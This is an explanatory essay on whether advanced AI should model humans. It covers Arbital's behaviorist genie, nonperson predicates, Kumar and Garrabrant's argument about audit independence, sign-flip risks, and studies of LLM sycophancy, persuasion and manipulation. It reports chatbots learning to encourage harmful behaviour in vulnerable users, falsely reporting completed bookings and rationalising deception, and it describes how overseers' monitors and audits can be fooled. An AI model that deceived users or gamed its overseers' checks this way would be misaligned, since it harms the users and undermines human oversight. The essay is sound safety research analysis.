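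Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how the AI might also become mistaken about where it is. Suppose the AI concludes that a distant superintelligence is running a million copies of it, all with the same experiences as the original on Earth. It can't tell which one it is. If it treats each as equally likely, it gives itself a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being on Earth. Suppose too that its goal is to do what the people typing its instructions really want. It now believes that those people are almost certainly part of a simulation, where the superintelligence can decide what they want. The damage comes from the AI's own reasoning about what the superintelligence would do, so nothing has to travel to Earth.

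A commenter on Arbital answered that an AI that kept acting on this belief would keep being wrong, and should have learned better by the hundredth time. The reply was that the superintelligence might really run the copies, since they would take few resources. The AI's belief then wouldn't be an error, and a method for removing false beliefs might leave it in place. Christiano, who had described the problem himself, didn't think it was the place to focus for now. But keeping the AI from thinking about aliens might at least have little downside, because no known job for a genie requires it. No aliens are visible, so leaving them out shouldn't distort the rest of the AI's picture of the world. People are much harder to leave out, since they affect nearly everything in a laboratory.

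The restriction is also meant to hinder deception and self-improvement. A genie without a detailed model of its programmers would have trouble working out which false reports they would believe. It would also have trouble designing a better AI if the limit on modeling minds applied to its own mind and to any it might build. Arbital claims only that this makes self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". That caution seems right because, as Hubinger noted about STEM AI, a learning algorithm is just mathematics, so a system could write one without representing any mind.

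### Sending questions about people to approved models

Arbital describes two broad ways to build a behaviorist genie. One is a cleanly designed system, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and passes that part to an approved model.

Suppose the AGI has to predict how long a test of the scanner will take. The time depends mostly on motors and lasers, but partly on how quickly the technician changes the samples. The AGI has to recognize that this last part concerns a person and pass it to the approved model, which returns an estimate like "about four minutes". The AGI then uses that estimate without working out why she takes that long.

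A behaviorist genie has to recognize every case where it might model a human mind, including when it predicts things that people affect only partly. It needs a class of human models that are clearly not people, and perhaps a special exception for the programmers, so that it can model some of their intentions in enough detail to follow an order but not enough to manipulate them. It also needs a way to notice when it has started to think about a distant civilization. If it rewrites itself, it has to keep all of these safeguards.

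Certifying that a model is not a person is the job of what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate. This is a test $N$ that takes a program $x$ and gives

$$N(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is a person} \\ 0 \text{ or } 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is not a person.} \end{cases}$$

A result of 0 guarantees that the program is not a person, while a result of 1 means "don't know". The builders can use several tests together and approve a program if any of them gives 0:

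$$N(x) = \min\big(N_1(x), N_2(x), \ldots, N_k(x)\big).$$

If none of the tests ever gives 0 for a person, the combination doesn't either, so adding a sound test can only increase the number of programs the AI may use. A test that always gives 1 meets the definition because it never gives 0 for a person, but it approves no programs. A useful test has to approve programs complicated enough to predict how a technician works. The builders would need the same assurance about every subprogram the AI might add to itself.

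Yudkowsky hoped that quick tests would show that most of an AI's models aren't conscious, and that only models of people would need more specialized tests. In theory, the builders would need to understand consciousness only well enough to be sure that certain things don't have it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial tests of this kind, and he suspected that in practice people can't resolve just part of their confusion about consciousness.

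Approving a whole class of seemingly harmless models at once, such as models of objects attracting each other by gravity, may not keep the AI from modeling people. A large enough system of such objects could in principle work as a computer, and that computer could simulate a person. As with the Outcome Pump, an AI that is trying to predict the technician as accurately as possible, and may use only gravity models, has some reason to build a simulation of her from them.

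Even a very good test could fail under this pressure. Suppose it wrongly clears one person-like model in a million. If the AI screens ten million such models, about ten will pass. These may also predict better than the other models that pass, in which case the AI will tend to choose them.

Bogdan Butnaru, another commenter on Arbital, noticed that the test is itself a program. If the test works by running the suspect program and asking whether it feels conscious, the mind crime has happened by the time the answer arrives. A subtler analysis might also create a mind by accident, and the builders can't use the test to check itself until they know it is safe to run. They can't simply ask the AI to invent a test either, because it would probably have to simulate people thinking to work out what they would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought.

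The other weak point is recognizing a model of the technician. As with the basement in Arbital's example, such a model can form without being labeled as one, and a number that the system uses to predict laboratory delays might come to track her mood. This may not matter for some of the five aims. A single number that rises when she is irritable is hardly a person, and it would be little help to a system trying to deceive her. The danger grows if the system keeps adding such numbers because each slightly improves its predictions.

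### Building from known algorithms

The other approach is to start with a system that has little ability to model people and try to keep it that way. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI) describes this type of AI. People build it from algorithms they understand, and it gets its advantage from something like a very large computing cluster. They watch its processes and the problems it works on, and they don't let it redesign itself.

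Because the builders know what kinds of model each part can form, they don't need a test that can judge every conceivable program. But they do need people to approve each new subject before the system thinks about it. Arbital raises the problem of a system that tries to open a new area of human modeling once per second, with somebody checking every attempt by hand. If each check takes one minute, the 86,400 checks a day would keep 60 people busy at all times, which requires 180 people in eight-hour shifts, and they would all have to stay alert.

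Forbidding the system to change itself may not stop it from finding other ways to think. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they built calculators. Similarly, an AI that handles questions about people badly might build a separate program to predict them if that would help it do its job. Supervisors might catch most attempts and miss a few. Arbital therefore proposes keeping the gap small between how such a system thinks and how it would choose to think, though the theory needed to do this is, according to Arbital, still very primitive.

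Large language models fit only part of the description. Their developers know the training algorithm but can't tell from it what the network has learned about people. A reply on the Arbital page allows for neural networks, as long as people can interpret the system's representations well enough to monitor its thoughts. So far, researchers can only partly do this.

Nobody knows whether a group using this approach could be first to build an AGI that matters. The answer depends on how much capability its rivals gain by letting their systems modify themselves. This uncertainty is one reason MIRI did not limit its own research to such designs.

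Christiano thought the behaviorist genie in general was so unlikely to be relevant that nobody should work on it until no urgent problems were left. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine builders who could more or less control an AI only until it started thinking about people. He thought such a failure would be a sign of something deeply wrong, which would probably cause trouble in some other way.

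This is a good objection to a rule that is only meant to restrain an AI already trying to harm its operators. It is weaker if modeling people also makes it harder for the operators to check whether the AI has done its job.

### Why audits become less independent

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a similar case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used "human model" broadly, to include any model of human values that an AI learns from what people say, choose or approve of, and any attempt to imitate how people think. Most practical alignment research relied on such models, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on methods that didn't.

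In one thought experiment, an AGI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first try it on data from an invented city and then on stranger data. The designs look sensible, and the system supplies figures and arguments to support them. The operators then have to decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the system had no model of people's judgment. It then couldn't aim to make a design look good to the operators, so a design that did look good to them would probably be good. A system that does model their judgment can produce a design that suits the city, one that suits the inspectors, or some mixture. People check the design by looking at it, so they can't easily tell which they have.

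An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 designs, of which 10% are good, and 90% of the good designs look good to inspectors. The systems differ only in the share of their bad designs that also look good, which is 5% for the system without a human model and 60% for the system that models what pleases the inspectors.

| Illustrative count | Without a human model | With a human model |
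|---|---|---|
| Good designs that look good | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad designs that look good | 45 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| All designs that look good | 135 | 630 |
| Chance that a good-looking design is good | 67% | 14% |

If $g$ is the share of designs that are good, $s$ the share of good designs that look good, and $f$ the share of bad designs that look good, the general rule is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{looks good}) = \frac{g\,s}{g\,s + (1-g)\,f}.$$

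The inspectors are equally careful in both cases, but their approval means much less in the second. They would approve 63% of the second system's designs and only 13.5% of the first's, so anyone who judged the systems by approval rate would trust the worse one.

These numbers hold only if knowing about people doesn't help the system design better transit. It might well help, since a planner who understands passengers should make fewer bad designs. But the improvement would have to be very large to make up for the weaker audit. With $f$ at 60%, about 57% of all the designs would have to be good, instead of 10%, for a good-looking design to be good 67% of the time.

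Leaving out human models doesn't make an audit fully independent. If the operators find a flaw, they will probably reject the design, change the system and try again, which favors versions whose flaws they can't see. Suppose every version is bad and each has a 5% chance of fooling them. The chance that at least one of 20 versions fools them is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. Choosing among 20 versions applies only about 4 bits of selection, while a system that scores a million designs by predicted approval applies about 20 bits every time it runs.

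*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives some evidence about optimizing for predicted approval. The researchers trained a model to predict which summaries people would prefer. They then trained several summarizers to score well on an early version of that model, optimizing some much harder than others, and had people compare the results with reference summaries. As the optimization got stronger, people liked the summaries less than the model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with their preferences.

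The people in this experiment weren't fooled, however. The summarizers had learned to score well on a faulty model of people's preferences, and people's own judgment was independent enough of that model to expose the problem. A more accurate model would have matched their judgment, but what people approve of can still differ from what is good. Their judgment would also have lost the independence that let them catch the fault. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about that situation, and the experiment doesn't show how common it would be.

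### Bugs and reversed values

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that even builders with a correct theory of alignment might make mistakes in implementing it. The system's behavior will then depend in some unintended way on what it knows, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather it didn't know what people care about.

If a bug made a system manipulate its operators, the system could use a good psychological model to predict which mistakes they would make, which loopholes they would overlook and how they would react to different behavior. A system without that model would have to learn all of this first. Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that if a system accurately represents human values, an enemy can threaten to do whatever the system considers worst unless it cooperates.

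The most extreme case is a system that knows exactly what people value and pursues the opposite. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (last edited in 2017), gives the name "hyperexistential" to outcomes worse than everyone's quick death. Suppose that an AGI contains a complete and correct measure $V$ of how good the world is by human standards. It needs only one minus sign to turn

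$$\text{maximize } V \quad\text{into}\quad \text{maximize } -V.$$

The altered AGI would be just as competent and know just as much about people, but it would look for the worst possible world. An AGI with a mistaken goal that doesn't involve people might kill everyone to make paperclips, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive and suffering.

Yudkowsky considers a patch in which the builders add a second term $W$ that ranks some trivial event, such as the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it, as worse than anything else. The AGI's goal is now $U = V + W$. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of $U$, the AGI maximizes $-V - W$. Because $W$ can fall much further than $V$, the AGI does this best by covering the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than a universe full of paperclips. An enemy making threats would also threaten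 to produce the paper.

The patch doesn't work on an AGI that can redesign itself. Nobody would produce the papers if the AGI's goal didn't single them out, so an AGI trying to prevent them can leave $W$ out of its successor. The builders could instead choose an event that would have happened a few times anyway. They would then have to set the event's weight so that the AGI spends a little effort preventing it without neglecting everything else.

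Yudkowsky prefers to leave $V$ out of a task-directed AGI, especially the parts that describe what people consider worse than death. If the AGI's goal is to make a scanner with as few errors as possible, reversing the sign would make it maximize errors. This could still be dangerous, but nothing in the goal identifies a fate worse than death. If people have to teach the system by labeling outcomes, they can label death and everything worse as "bad", so that the labels don't distinguish between them. An early AGI should therefore not try to learn all human values, even to serve them.

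Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this kind of distance can protect against every catastrophe. Any AGI strong enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, since removing its limits might be enough. People use calculators that give 34 for 17 + 17 without worrying much that a similar machine would give −34, because they can make the error unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks builders may have to handle the risk of extinction the same way, by making the error unlikely. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller set, so builders can stay well away from them.

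*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a real sign error, from an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language. The model still wrote fluently, but the reversed reward trained it toward negative sentiment. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

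More recent evidence comes from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which examines reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. The researchers fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. This reversed the model's preferences in seven areas the data didn't cover. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from.

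Both cases support the claim that a small change can turn a system that has learned what people prefer into one that prefers the opposite. Neither was close to a catastrophe. The 2019 model only wrote text, and reversing the reward model took deliberately harmful training data. A sign error in the reward is also easy to notice when the output is obviously bad, but the builders of a very capable system might not get the chance to correct it.

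Kumar and Garrabrant give two further reasons to avoid human models: mind crime, and the risk that a system may come to contain agents nobody intended. Both depend on the models becoming somewhat human themselves. Because people pursue goals, a search for programs that predict them well will include goal-directed programs, and the system might settle on one with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this second risk only slightly.

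They didn't regard their arguments as decisive, but they concluded that builders should decide early whether to use human models. Modeling people should be done very well if it is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. The choice of training data matters because an AI that learns in a computer-generated world is much less likely to pick up models of people than one that learns from human writing and video.

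### Telling physics from people

By 2021, Garrabrant thought that the 2019 essay had left out the strongest reason. He had long felt that modeling people was close to deceiving them, and he now had a clearer idea of what he meant by "close". He thought a system doing one might slip into the other, but he was more concerned about an overseer who can see part of what goes on inside a system and must judge whether it is behaving as intended.

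If overseers had a tool that showed roughly what a network is modeling, they could use it on the AGI designing the brain scanner. That job doesn't require a detailed model of a person, so if the tool found one, they could stop the system without having to work out whether its intentions were good.

Now suppose the overseers use the tool on an AGI that advises a government. It constantly models people, because it has to know what ministers believe and which explanations they will understand. It would need the same knowledge to mislead them, so the overseers can no longer treat a model of a minister as a warning sign and have to find out what the system is using it for. They can examine every flagged step if the tool flags 20 of the scanner system's 10,000 steps, but if it flags 9,000 of the adviser's, nearly all will be normal work, and a manipulative step will look much like the others.

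Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of real effort, people might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. He saw no hope for the harder task of distinguishing a system that is trying to manipulate a person from one that is legitimately trying to help. Someone who expects better tools for examining AI systems has less reason to accept his conclusion.

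His reason also partly answers Christiano's objection. The rule can be worth having even if an AI doesn't go out of control as soon as it thinks about people. The builders may not know whether they have solved alignment, and a ban on human models gives them a simpler sign that something is wrong.

The builders of a system that stops whenever it begins to model a person don't need a library of approved human models, or a proof that none of them is conscious. They still need a detector that can recognize a model of a person even when it isn't labeled as one, such as a variable for laboratory delays that has come to track the technician's mood. Garrabrant said the detector should look for something like mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. He didn't think mutual information itself was the right measure, and said the right one might be a concept nobody had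 invented yet.

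## What experiments on language models show about human models and manipulation

A language model is close to the opposite of a behaviorist genie. It learns from text that people wrote, its developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and many products give it notes about its user. Experiments on these models can show what AI systems do with knowledge of people and which kinds of knowledge matter most, but not how much safer a system without that knowledge would be, because every model tested learned from human text.

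### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. The main chatbot was an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that already had safety training and, before this training, behaved well in almost all the test situations.

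In some conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In others, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to report falsely that the booking had gone through.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to harm themselves, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% would. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged the 2% to harm themselves and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify the 2% when the notes didn't call them gullible.

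Limiting what a system knows about individuals would help here. Suppose two of 100 users reward only encouragement and the other 98 reward only good advice. A chatbot that can't tell them apart pleases 98 people by giving everyone good advice but only two by encouraging everyone, so training favors good advice. A chatbot that can tell them apart can please all 100 by encouraging only those two. This gains it just two more good ratings, but in the experiment a gain of about that size was enough for the chatbot to learn to tailor its replies this way.

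The bookings are a counterexample because no user could see the error, so the same lie worked on all of them. The model learned the lie by trial and error in training, without information about any particular user. A rule against detailed human models would not have prevented this unless the builders had also kept users' approval out of the training.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as it had before training. Adding examples of safe behavior improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about its success and began talking people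 out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

When a trained chatbot could write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes proposed deceiving the user for that reason. Reasoning like this would make it even harder for overseers to tell help from manipulation, a task Garrabrant already thought hopeless.

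No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior, so the result doesn't depend on one small model.

### Where flattery comes from

Much of the later evidence concerns a milder behavior called sycophancy, agreeing with users when the model ought to correct them. A sycophantic model doesn't necessarily steer users toward anything, so this is weaker evidence about manipulation, but researchers can measure sycophancy in the models that people use.

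*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often increases when developers train a model on human preferences, a stage meant to improve its behavior. The paper attributes this to flaws in people's feedback, which can lead a model to favor agreement over accuracy.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's feedback rewards agreement. They graded how far each answer agreed with the user in three public datasets where people had chosen between answers. In Anthropic's dataset, people chose the answer that agreed more with the user 35.5% of the time and the one that agreed less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study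 differences in values.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters still favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters disfavored it by 2.3. Whether raters reward flattery therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what they think they are judging.

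Developers also use language models as judges in place of people, and the instructions for these judges can accidentally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to have this effect. For each value, one grading guide favored it and another favored its opposite. The guide favoring social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

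They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with each guide. The rate of wrongly agreeing with users was 39.9% for the copies trained to show the values and 36.9% for the others. The difference was small but had the same direction for all 20 values. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the result is evidence that a badly written guide can cause flattery, but it doesn't show how often guides do.

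Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage of training at which the behavior begins. They compared 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to continue text, to finished assistants. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each option. They measured how firmly a model held its answer by

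$$\text{lead} = \log \frac{p(\text{its own answer})}{p(\text{the suggested answer})}.$$

A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it removes that answer's whole lead over the suggested one. Suppose an assistant gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, while a base model gives them 40% and 20%. Measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, the leads are about 2.1 and 0.7. A suggestion that takes 1.5 off both leads will change the base model's answer but not the assistant's. Yao and colleagues found that finished assistants have much larger leads than base models, so counting changed answers can make assistants look more independent than they are.

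Base models gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 200 checks of which of two suggestions had more influence, the base model and the finished model trained from it agreed 196 times. Models therefore learn roughly whom to believe from human text, before anyone rates their answers.

Models became prone to giving in to objections later in training. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence.

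Preference training isn't the only cause of this. In the Tülu 3 family, the version that gave in most often had been trained only to imitate example conversations, and preference training then made it give in less. In the OLMo 2 family, each training stage made the problem worse. Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers looked only at single-letter answers, so a model that reasons before it answers might behave differently.

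### What a profile of the user adds

Many assistants store notes about their users and read them before answering. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that such profiles were associated with more agreement with the user, although there were exceptions, including Llama 4 Scout.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect in 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. They compared how often the models wrongly agreed when different kinds of text came before the message:

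| Text placed before the message | Change in wrongful agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| Long conversations with that person or another, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of a different person | Little change |
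| A long conversation about science and mathematics | −1.45 |

Giving the models a correct profile of the user increased wrongful agreement in all of them, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were using the information about the person and not just reacting to the presence of a profile. Tests with invented users and deliberately leading messages can show how sensitive a model is, but not how often it flatters people in ordinary use.

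*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, by contrast, that the details of a profile matter less. It sorted cases of sycophancy by how many different profiles produced it on the same question. Only 5.5% of the cases were specific to a few profiles, while in 57.8% at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. The models may have been inclined to flatter anyone on some of those questions, whatever the profile. But if almost any profile can make a model more agreeable, removing a few sensitive details won't help much.

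### Does persuasion depend on knowing the individual?

The plan in which an AGI persuades ministers to ban AGI projects looked dangerous partly because the AGI would have to predict how each minister would react. Experiments on political persuasion suggest that a system can change people's minds while knowing little about each person.

In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, and compared how much each change added to the average shift in opinion:

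| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts changes of opinion, in open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, in developers' own finished models | 0.63 |

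The personal information included the participant's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it. In some versions, the researchers also trained the system on details such as age, gender and party. No version added more than one point.

Strategies that depend on understanding the listener also did poorly. Moral reframing presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens to the answers. Both were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful instruction was to provide information, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

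The 0.43 points measure only the effect of giving the model extra information about a participant. A model without this information still read everything the participant wrote and could adapt to it. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of this advantage may have come from adapting to the person, but a conversation also has room for more facts.

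The method that chose replies by predicted effect also used a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the predictor on 56,283 conversations to estimate how a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest estimate. Choosing the best of 12 is fewer than 4 bits of selection, yet in open models it added about five times as much persuasion as personal information did. It raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. General knowledge of what changes people's minds can therefore be dangerous even if knowledge of individuals adds little.

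The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An AGI rewarded for convincing its operators might likewise become more persuasive and less accurate, even if it knew nothing about them personally.

### Persuading more people than experts can

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

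AI shifted political opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practicing against the AI that had beaten them. The tool showed them how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters' replies got longer and contained more facts, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

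That lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at about the length and speed of a debater. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI presumably knew as much about people as before, but it could no longer give them so much information so quickly.

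The number of claims a speaker made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence. This suggests AI can change what people do, as well as what they say in surveys.

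Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But an AGI's operators would presumably talk with it every day, which would give it far more chances to influence them than a stranger has in a single conversation.

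These results are only partly reassuring for a behaviorist genie. An AGI with no detailed model of its operators could still send them a long, fast stream of technical claims in support of a scanner design, and they might accept the design because they couldn't check every claim. The AGI would not have chosen the claims for their effect on the operators, which is the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. The operators might also be safer if they limited the length and speed of its messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But the AI in that experiment was still as persuasive as a coached debater under those limits, so they wouldn't make it safe to have a misaligned system argue for its own plans.

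### Can builders remove the ability to model minds?

If knowledge of people is dangerous, builders might try to remove it from a language model and keep the rest of what the model knows. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe or want. A common test uses a story in which James puts his keys in a drawer and goes for a run, and Linda moves them to a cabinet while he is away. Someone with theory of mind knows that James will look in the drawer, even though the keys are in the cabinet.

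Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that this ability depends on in 15 open language models. They had each model complete stories of this kind and scored every parameter by how sensitive its errors were to that parameter:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the parameter and $\ell_i$ is the model's error on story $i$. They took the parameters with the highest scores and left out any that were also important for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced each of the remaining ones with the average value of the parameters around it.

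The researchers never changed more than five parameters in every 100,000, but the effect was often large. The score of the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 fell from 61.7 to 49.0 on the theory-of-mind stories. On the stories in which a person reads a misleading label on a bag and doesn't look inside, it fell from 66 to 32. Changing the same number of parameters at random made almost no difference.

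Besides the damage to theory of mind, most of the altered models became worse at repeating a passage word for word and at a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. Wu and colleagues traced this to the part of the network that keeps track of word order. That makes sense, because predicting where James will look requires working out whether Linda moved the keys before or after he left. The changed parameters seem to support many kinds of reading, including reading about what people believe.

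The individual scores also make it doubtful that the researchers had found theory of mind itself. After the change, the score of the Llama 3 version trained as an assistant rose from 87.5 to 96 on the bag story. But when the story said that the person had opened the bag and looked inside, its score fell from 41 to 17. The model seems to have become worse at tracking what had happened in the story, but may have kept its ability to make predictions about a mistaken person. One version of Qwen 2.5 had almost the same average score before and after the change. Jamba, which doesn't encode word order in the same way, improved slightly.

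Wu and colleagues tried changes of different sizes and reported the one that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score the most. Their results are therefore closer to the method's maximum effect than to its typical effect, yet the models still kept most of their theory-of-mind ability. A builder who wanted to be sure that a system couldn't model its operators would need to remove far more of that ability, and would probably damage the system's general reading ability further.

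*CoSToM* (2026) is about steering theory of mind in language models rather than removing it. Even a well-steered system can still model people, so its overseers would have to trust the steering.

The experiment on sparse parameters doesn't show whether builders could leave theory of mind out from the start. Wu and colleagues damaged models that had already learned language from human writing, where following a story involves following what its characters believe. A system trained only on molecular simulations might never form that connection. Filtering worked for specialized knowledge of biology, but people appear in nearly all ordinary text, so filtering them out would leave little of it.

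A less ambitious approach leaves the general ability in place and withholds information about particular people. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses they share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile from a model when the task calls for correcting that user.

This works less well once a system talks with the same people for a long time. In the political conversations Williams and colleagues studied, the chatbot inferred users' opinions from how they phrased their questions, then learned to agree even with extreme ones. An AGI designing the brain scanner might exchange thousands of messages with a few technicians, and those messages would contain enough information to build a profile of them even if nobody gave it one.

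## What is lost without human models

An AGI designing a brain scanner could do most of its work without knowing much about people, but few other jobs are like that. Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on systems without human models, yet their *Thoughts on Human Models* describes four ways such a system would be hard to build or use. Their example, an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, would face all four difficulties.

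### Planning transit without passengers

If an AGI is excellent at tunnels, motors and timetables but has no model of what passengers want, somebody has to turn "a good transit system" into a problem that doesn't mention people, such as moving a certain number of 75-kilogram loads between certain points each hour at the lowest cost. Kumar and Garrabrant say that either people or other systems without human models would have to do this for every useful task. For transit, this is a large part of the planning, because whoever specifies the problem has to decide how long a wait is acceptable and how many nearly empty night trains are worth running.

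A system that had mastered theorem proving or building things atom by atom would pose the same problem on a larger scale. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how anyone would use it to make the future better. Giving everyone, or only a few people, access to a superintelligent system that doesn't encode their values would not obviously lead to a future they would want.

The transit problem would also reveal a good deal about people even after the planners removed every mention of them. If the loads peak at eight in the morning and five in the afternoon and drop for two days in every seven, the AGI could infer that they belong to creatures who sleep at night and share a working week. A limit on acceleration would reveal how easily those creatures fall over. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah and his colleagues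 have tried to use such traces. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it.

Whether a fact about people matters depends on what the AGI can do with it. Knowing how inspectors phrase their objections might help it persuade one to overlook a weak bridge, while knowing that passengers sleep at night wouldn't.

The planners may also leave something important out of the problem. Suppose they ask for the lowest total travel time that the budget allows. One stop delays 900 passengers by 40 seconds each and saves 20 other people a 15-minute walk. Closing it saves the passengers 600 minutes in total and adds 300 minutes of walking for the others, so the AGI closes it. Some of those 20 people may be unable to walk that far, which a human planner would have thought of without being told. Designers increasingly prefer vaguer instructions, such as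 "do what I mean", because explicit ones fail in this way. But the AGI then has to work out what they mean, and Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how it could do so without modeling them.

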